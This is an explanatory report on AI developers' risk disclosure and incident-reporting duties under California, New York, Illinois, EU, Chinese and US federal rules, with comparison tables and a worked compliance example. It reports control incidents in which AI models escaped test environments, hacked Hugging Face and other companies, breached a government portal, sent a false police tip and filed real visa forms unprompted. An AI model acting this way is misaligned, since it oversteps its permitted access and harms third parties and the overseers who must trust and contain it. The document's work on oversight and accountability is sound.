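# Risk disclosure and incident reporting by AI developers to outside overseers

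## What developers report to outsiders, and why

AI companies have two formal ways to tell outside overseers about the dangers and failures of their models. A risk disclosure describes what a model could do and how the developer contains it, while an incident report notifies overseers that something has already gone wrong. Both mainly concern frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which train models at or near the limit of current capability. The overseers who receive or check this information are regulators, government institutes and independent evaluators.

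Overseers depend on these reports because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. A developer knows how it trained a model, what the model did under test and which safeguards failed. Outsiders can try only the models the company releases. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, call this an information deficit between industry and government. It has left regulators unprepared before. Early drafts of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, did not address foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on what they publish. The average score was 47% for information on risks, 31% for measures against those risks and 15% for the effects of models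 once in use. The index counts only public information, so developers with low scores may still disclose more to governments in confidence.

Several incidents in 2026 came to light late or indirectly. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its infrastructure. OpenAI revealed only days later that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the models had broken out of a testing environment. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes two further cases. OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google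 took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment.

Incidents can go unreported because the developer has not noticed them, as well as because it keeps them secret. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

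A report should give overseers information they can act on and check. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a developer that reports new cyber or biological capabilities, so that national security experts in government could propose further tests of the model or new rules for it. Incident reports can also help prevent a repeat, spot new kinds of risk, check whether safeguards work and price insurance, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Bommasani and colleagues treat transparency as a means to accountability, though often an insufficient one. They argue for "trust but verify", in which the developer supplies what only it knows and somebody independent can test its claims.

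### Models, agents and the events that go into reports

Most reports concern a model, an agent built on it, or both. A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model outside the developer's control. An AI agent is a model connected to software tools, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. The fullest official definition of an agent is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), October 2026 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance defines agents as systems that can interact with an environment, receive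 information and carry out actions on their own in pursuit of a given goal.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. To evaluate an agent, testers often give it a task inside a closed copy of a real computer system. Internal use is the developer's own use of a model inside the company, for instance to write code, including models that never go on sale. A model used only internally can still affect people outside the company, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Bommasani and colleagues draw a comparison with biosecurity, where rules govern research inside a laboratory even if nothing ever leaves it.

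The events that a developer may have to report differ mainly in who or what caused them. In a case of misuse, a person uses a model for a harmful purpose, as when a criminal gets a chatbot to write software for breaking into a hospital's network. In a theft of model weights, someone steals the model itself. An employee might copy an unreleased model and sell it, for example. Users can also be harmed without anyone intending it, such as when a chatbot states the wrong dose of a medicine and the person who asked falls ill.

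In a control incident, the agent itself oversteps its limits. The federal guidance describes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. Hoefer describes an example that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy did not load, the model went to the State Department's public website and submitted the real form instead. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way in May and August. It processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems, but the model had still left the practice environment without instructions to do so.

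The word "uninstructed" excludes cases of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in a web page or document that an agent will read. If the agent obeys, the attacker has instructed it, so the guidance does not treat the agent as the primary cause, even if the damage is identical to that of a control incident. The guidance also separates control incidents, where an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or information is the target. The Hugging Face attack was both. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves machinery without permission may cause a control incident without any break-in.

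A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but foreseeably could have. For example, engineers might discover that a test machine meant to be cut off from the internet has had an open connection all week, though no agent has used it. The discovery exposes a weakness that, next time, an agent may find before engineers do.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on the definition of "incident" as of July 2025. It defined an incident by its effects, as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so. The federal definition of a control incident depends on the agent's conduct, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. An agent that switched off its own monitoring inside a laboratory and harmed nobody would fit the federal definition, but it would be at most a near miss under the definition based on effects.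 Each reporting law also sets its own threshold, so a developer can have a serious event without a legal duty to report it. California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Disclosure, reporting, sharing and response

Developers make routine risk disclosures on a regular schedule or before a product launch, whether or not anything has gone wrong. They use two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out the developer's own rules for assessing and managing severe risks. A risk report applies such rules to actual models, describing their dangers and the evidence that the developer has contained them.

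Three other activities begin closer to the point where something goes wrong, and people often use their names interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguished them in a May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge that is mostly voluntary and depends on trust. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. Incident response is containing the event and recovering from it.

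| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a defined period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several directions at once | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight of safety and security | Containment and repair |
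| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

A single incident can require response, reporting, information sharing and a change to the next risk report. If an agent escapes from a test and enters another company's network, the developer's engineers respond by shutting it down and closing the gap it used. The legal team reports the incident to a regulator. The developer shares information by warning other developers whose test systems have the same gap. It also has to change its next risk report, because its claim that the test environment was secure has turned out to be false.

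The Forum gives two practical reasons for keeping the activities apart. If a remark in a sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will say less there. A duty to report also does not create the staff and procedures needed to handle the reports. Both points are persuasive, though the Forum represents companies that would bear the duties. Its brief also favours narrow definitions of a reportable incident, with near misses left mostly to voluntary channels. GovAI instead recommends mandatory reporting that includes near misses. Outside industry, Bommasani and colleagues, writing for the state of California, also advise starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find. They would then widen the criteria with experience.

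Companies have the duty to file reports, but the authority that receives them may well respond with questions. According to Fischer and Presta, when OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, the Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

### From voluntary promises to law

The present rules grew out of voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would publish a report on each significant new public release, including the safety evaluations they had run. They would also protect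 unreleased model weights and work towards sharing information with governments and one another about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. They did not promise to notify anyone of particular incidents, and the public reports covered only released models, which left out internal use.

A binding federal requirement followed on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. According to Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), the order based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training of powerful models, who owned and held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Kolt and colleagues give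 the initial threshold as more than 10^26 computing operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. These were routine disclosures rather than incident reports. In March 2024, the Georgetown research centre CSET found that the United States had no significant legislative initiative for an incident reporting framework, and it proposed a framework combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

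Kolt and colleagues proposed a fuller scheme in the same year. Developers would send details of current and upcoming training runs only to government, because these are commercially sensitive. Risk assessments and reports of safety incidents and near misses would go to government, independent experts and those developers that contributed reports themselves. Governments receiving this information would need secure systems, technical competence, the authority to act and independence. Much of today's law covers the same kinds of information, but the exchange among developers has remained mostly voluntary.

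President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. CIO Dive reported that he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. The federal requirement had lasted less than fifteen months. In June 2026 the administration partly reversed course with Executive Order 14409, which expands national security oversight of advanced models but keeps it voluntary. The October guidance on control incidents is also voluntary.

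The EU and several US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report safety information. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, which became the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes the next bill, SB 53, as an attempt to turn the report's recommendations into law. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. It covers both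 routine disclosure and incident reporting. The most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws of their own.

### The order of the work

Well before any incident, a developer must find out which laws apply to it, what each requires and which office receives its filings. It then makes routine disclosures, which also give an overseer a baseline for measuring later events. The developer must also notice when something goes wrong, which takes monitoring and records good enough to reconstruct what an agent did. It must then decide whether the event meets a legal definition, often while the facts are still incomplete.

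If the event qualifies, the developer notifies the overseer, then investigates. The federal guidance lists reporting as the last of its five stages, after preparation, detection, response and recovery, but it also tells companies to consult all the practices throughout an incident. A company that follows the stages in order will report late. OpenAI reported late in Australia, and later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. A first notice can therefore be short and provisional, provided the developer corrects it as the investigation proceeds. In the last step, follow-up, the developer repairs what failed and the overseer checks that the repair was made.

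## Which developers must report, and to whom

A developer's reporting duties depend mostly on how much computing went into training its largest model, how much revenue the company earned last year, where people develop or use the model, and what kind of product it sells. As of December 2026, the binding regimes differ in how they use these factors.

| Regime | Whom it covers | Who receives incident reports | Start of the duty | Maximum penalty |
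|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation, only for developers above $500 million in revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, but only for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; same revenue limit |
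| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 1 January 2027 | Same as New York |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models, with a presumption at 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
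| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, whatever their compute or revenue | National market surveillance authorities | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Set by each member state |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Network operators in China; no compute or revenue threshold | For most companies, the provincial cyberspace administration | 1 November 2025 | Under the Cybersecurity Law, up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |

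### The three state laws

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier developer in nearly the same words. California's SB 53, which the legal archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations used to train a model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer makes. If a company uses 9×10^25 operations to train a model and another 2×10^25 to refine it, the total of 1.1×10^26 exceeds the threshold, even though neither stage does so alone.

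A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, even if it never finishes or sells the model. A developer should check whether it qualifies when it plans a run, because an incident during training could already be reportable.

The laws place heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates include any company under common control, and the total is not limited to revenue from AI, so a small laboratory inside a large retail group would count as large.

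The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the duty to report incidents applies regardless of revenue. SB 53's penalty clauses, however, name only large frontier developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES, but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to report one. This is a weakness, since a well-funded laboratory can train frontier models years before it earns $500 million.

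The laws also differ in their geographical reach. New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operating in whole or in part in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities doing academic research. SB 53 has no such geographical limit, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers think it may reach developers outside California. In Illinois, the duty to register depends on activity in the state, but the clause on incident reports has no similar condition. These differences will matter little to most commercial developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states anyway.

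California takes reports through a secure portal. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, developers and members of the public can use it to report critical safety incidents, and developers can also submit periodic summaries of risks from internal use. In New York, a new office within a financial regulator will administer the law. In Illinois, reports must go to two offices, the state Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. In all three states, an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also go to an authority that can act on it, such as the police.

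New York and Illinois add a registration duty that SB 53 lacks. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses and main owners, along with three contacts, the first of whom must answer official inquiries. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same details. The statement must be renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the information changes materially. Developers also pay a share of each scheme's running costs. A developer with a missing or false statement can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, on top of the penalties in the table.

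Both states will publish a list of the developers that have registered. The list will show outsiders which developers accept that the law covers them, but it will be harder to spot a company that should have registered and did not, because public accounts often include revenue but usually not training compute. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who falls within them.

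Anyone checking these laws needs the latest text. New York's legislature repealed and replaced the version of the RAISE Act it had passed in 2025. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the compute and revenue thresholds among the changes, so a summary of the original bill is wrong about which developers are covered. The new office can also make rules, including additional reporting requirements. In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Incident reporting and registration begin on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to publish a safety framework and start annual independent audits.

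### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute reaches 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the threshold, but may argue that it poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Article 55 has no revenue test, so a company too small for most of SB 53's duties can still be subject to all of Article 55's.

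The EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and is now in force. The amendment did not postpone the reporting duty for systemic-risk models. Under the amended *Article 113*, the chapter that contains Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, except for Article 101, which lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models and began to apply a year later. As adopted in 2024, Article 101 caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For almost any frontier developer, that cap is far higher than the fines possible under American state laws.

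Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished applications rather than the models underneath them. They include certain tools for sorting job applicants, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. Providers of these systems report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities, which police product safety in each member state (Latham & Watkins, 2025). A developer that sells both a systemic-risk model and a hiring tool built on it may therefore have to report under both articles, possibly to different offices. It is worth checking who supervises the tool, because the amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

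The amendment also changed the timetable for high-risk systems. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. These dates are for the requirements on high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter from Article 73. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk start on the same dates, so the Article 73 duty on providers has little to apply to until then. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 when it expected the rules to apply from August 2026. That date is out of date, but both documents remain useful for preparing a report.

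### China, and countries without a duty

China has no direct counterpart to the American category of "critical safety incident". Its Administrative Measures for National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting apply to companies that build or run networks in China or provide services over them, whether or not they develop AI. Operators of critical infrastructure report to the authority responsible for their sector and to the police. Most other companies report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator.

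Under these rules, the duty to report depends on damage to networks and data. If an agent broke out of a test in Shanghai and disrupted another company's servers, its developer might have to report a cybersecurity incident. The developer would have little reason under the same rules to report an agent that deceived its monitoring software but did no damage.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks, have a system for managing safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. These submissions are closer to risk disclosures than to incident reports, and South Korea does not separately require developers to notify the government of each incident.

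Neither the United Kingdom nor Australia has a law in force that specifically requires frontier developers to report AI incidents. Their data protection laws apply if an incident exposes personal information, and operators of critical infrastructure have their own reporting duties. No AI-specific deadline therefore applied when OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach.

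Such gaps are common. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting risk incidents and sharing near misses. This method would miss a confidential channel between a company and a government, but an overseas developer could hardly be expected to find one either.

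### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute specifically requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes general laws that apply in particular cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data, and some federal statutes do the same for healthcare and finance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its product's safety.

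Google and Meta already have to follow the investor rule, and Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, can expect it to apply once its shares trade. But if a model deceives its testers inside a laboratory without exposing data or costing investors money, the company may have no clear federal duty to tell anyone.

The White House has tried to narrow this gap without waiting for Congress. In late September 2026 it released the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. Fischer and Presta describe it as a commitment to four layers of controls and audits, but two months after its release they still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report a model's escape.

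The administration used stronger language in October, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report such events at once and repair any damage promptly. According to Hoefer, the group held its first formal meeting within days and assigned Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force's demand is political, and no statute sets a penalty for ignoring it, but a developer would be unwise to do so given how much business the large laboratories do with the government.

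The federal practices for control incidents came out the day after that meeting. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center and CISA are among the bodies that wrote them. In its announcement of 20 October, the NSA (2026) describes ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to and recovering from control incidents. The guidance itself adds reporting as a fifth stage. The practices are voluntary, though the agencies "strongly encourage" organisations to adopt them.

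The practices also cover fewer kinds of incidents than interest the task force. Hoefer notes that the task force is interested in breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The guidance concentrates on control incidents and provides channels for reporting them and near misses to the three agencies.

State law could give federal guidance more force. Under SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead. After that, failing to meet the federal standard violates the state law. New York has a similar provision, but the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report at the same time. In Illinois, the federal document must also require independent audits.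 The October practices would need an official designation before a developer could rely on them this way.

### Bills before Congress

Three proposals would create firmer federal duties. None had become law by 4 December 2026, when the publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how the government would learn that a model is dangerous.

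The FRONTIER Act comes closest to the state laws. As introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, it would require any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident is broader than the states', since it includes losing control of a model even if nobody is hurt. The bill also bases some requirements on spending as well as revenue. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to adopt a safety framework, undergo an annual audit and register. Those with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed outside body for ongoing assessment.

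Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, giving the regulator a chance to examine the model before customers could use it. This requirement would not by itself reveal an accident with a model that a company uses only internally, and the attack on Hugging Face began with such an accident.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place inside AI companies government evaluators who could learn of an incident without waiting for the developer to decide it was reportable. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so it would do little for overseers in the near term.

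For compliance teams, the most important change may be how these proposals treat state law. The July version of FRONTIER would have overridden the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Transformer, none of the three current proposals would override stronger state rules. Developers therefore have reason to prepare for 1 January rather than wait for Congress.

### A worked example

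Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue last year and sells a model in California and the EU that was trained with 2×10^26 operations. That is twice California's compute threshold for a frontier model and 20 times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The developer's revenue makes it a large frontier developer in California but doesn't affect whether Article 55 applies.

| Recipient | What the developer owes | From |
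|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Reports of critical safety incidents, and regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Now |
| The public, through the company's website | A safety framework, and a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Now |
| European Commission, including its AI Office | Notice that the model has reached the EU threshold, and reports of serious incidents | Now |
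| National market surveillance authorities in the EU | Reports of serious incidents, if the company itself provides a high-risk system | In practice, December 2027 at the earliest |
| US federal government | No AI-specific report; general rules apply if, for example, the company is listed and suffers a material cybersecurity incident | Now |

The company must then check whether it sells only in California and the EU. If a customer in Manhattan can subscribe online, the model is very probably deployed partly in New York. From 1 January 2027, the company would then have to file incident reports and a disclosure statement with the office in the Department of Financial Services. The company must make the same check for registration in Illinois. For incident reports, it is safer to assume that Illinois law applies, because its reporting clause has no territorial limit. South Korean and Chinese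 rules are relevant only if the company does business in those countries.

This developer could be fined up to $1 million in California for one failure to report, about 0.17% of its annual revenue. In the EU, it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover ($18 million) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

If the developer instead had $400 million in revenue, it would still have to report incidents to Cal OES, but it would not have to provide a safety framework or the regular summaries, and SB 53's civil penalties would not apply. Its duties under Article 55 would not change. If it had instead trained the model with 5×10^25 operations, the state laws would no longer apply, but the EU duties would remain. A company near either threshold needs to track its training compute, including later refinements, and check its group revenue at the end of each calendar year.

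## Routine disclosure of risk assessments

A large frontier developer must give outsiders a series of documents even when nothing has gone wrong. Some are tied to a model's training or release, and others are due on a regular schedule.

| Document | When it is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Always on the website; yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
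| California: transparency report | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| California: summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence |
| EU: notice of the compute threshold | Within two weeks of reaching it, or of knowing that the model will reach it | European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice: framework | Final within four weeks of that notice and two weeks before the model goes on the market; sent within five business days | AI Office |
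| EU Code of Practice: model report | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of 15 business days | AI Office |

The California documents deal only with "catastrophic risk". SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives individual users bad medical advice falls outside the definition.

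### The safety framework

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 on routine disclosure, requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model capable of causing a catastrophe, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and its response to critical safety incidents. It must also explain how the developer manages risk from internal use, such as the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

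Each developer chooses its own capability thresholds, so an overseer learns little from comparing how many thresholds two companies' models have crossed. Google uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities it would need to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new biological weapon.

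Under SB 53, a large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law does not define the term, so developers must judge for themselves which edits require a justification.

Some frameworks change several times a year, so anyone judging a company's past conduct needs the version that was in force at the time. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026 and keeps the old ones online (Anthropic, 2026). The largest change came in February. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version of the policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The rewritten policy separates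 what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following those recommendations unilaterally. The company argues that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

Overseers also need the right document. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework. The policy is better known and may be more informative, but the compliance framework is the one California can hold the company to.

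### The report at a model's release

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. California asks every such developer for:

- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

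None of this information concerns danger, and only large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and anything else they did to follow their framework. The developer in the previous section, with $400 million in revenue, could therefore release its model with a report that doesn't mention risk.

Developers can put the required information in a system card, the technical report that many already publish with a new model. SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail for the summaries and leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify each redaction. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law excuses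 statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

System cards differ in scope. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives methods and results for tests of malicious use, loss of control, and abilities that could help with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro covers similar abilities, along with the ability to do machine learning research. It also takes what Google calls an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model acts on aims its developer would reject.

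Before SB 53, a developer that released a model without any report violated at most a voluntary commitment. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 with no system card, and Fortune (2025) found that the card was still missing on 9 April. Critics said Google had violated commitments it made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit. A large developer that did the same today with a model above the compute threshold would risk a civil penalty in California.

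### Periodic accounts of internal use

SB 53 does not require a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company, because the report is tied to deployment, which the law defines as making a model available to a third party. Instead, every three months, a large developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can set another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing.

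The duty is limited to summaries of assessments the developer has made. The law does not require a new assessment each quarter or specify what an assessment must contain. A summary can also go out of date quickly. If a developer files on 1 April and starts using a more dangerous model on 2 April, Cal OES may not hear of it until July.

Anthropic publishes more than this under its own policy. It promises a risk report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some internal ones. It includes an internal model if, in the company's judgement, the model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any in an earlier report. Models doing large-scale, fully autonomous research are always included. If Anthropic identifies such an internal model between reports and has not yet published an analysis of comparable risks, it has 30 days to publish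 one. The 30 days start when the company decides that the model poses greater risks, even if staff have already been using it, so outsiders should ask for the date of that decision and the date staff began using the model.

### What the European Commission and its AI Office receive

Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the EU's compute threshold or after the provider learns that it will, whichever comes first. Many developers will know before the training run ends because they plan their computing budgets in advance. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the threshold.

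Most of the detail about later reports comes from the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider can demonstrate compliance in other ways. CSET expects signatories to have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, although, according to the Code, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

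A signatory must finish its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The model report is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must meanwhile send an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

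Those reasons are the most useful part of the European report. The provider must explain why it considers the systemic risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate its justification. It must also describe the model, document how it assessed and reduced each risk, and include reports from any outside evaluators. Signatories update the report when something materially undermines their justification. They update reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed.

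The AI Office sees much more than the public does. Signatories publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission has had the power to demand information and order a model's recall since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### What makes a risk report usable

A risk report should let readers follow the reasoning from a possible harm to a conclusion about how much danger remains, and see where that reasoning could fail. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, at 186 pages, is among the most detailed any developer has published. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it closely in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He was grateful that the company had disclosed so much, some of it alarming, but he disputed several of the report's arguments.

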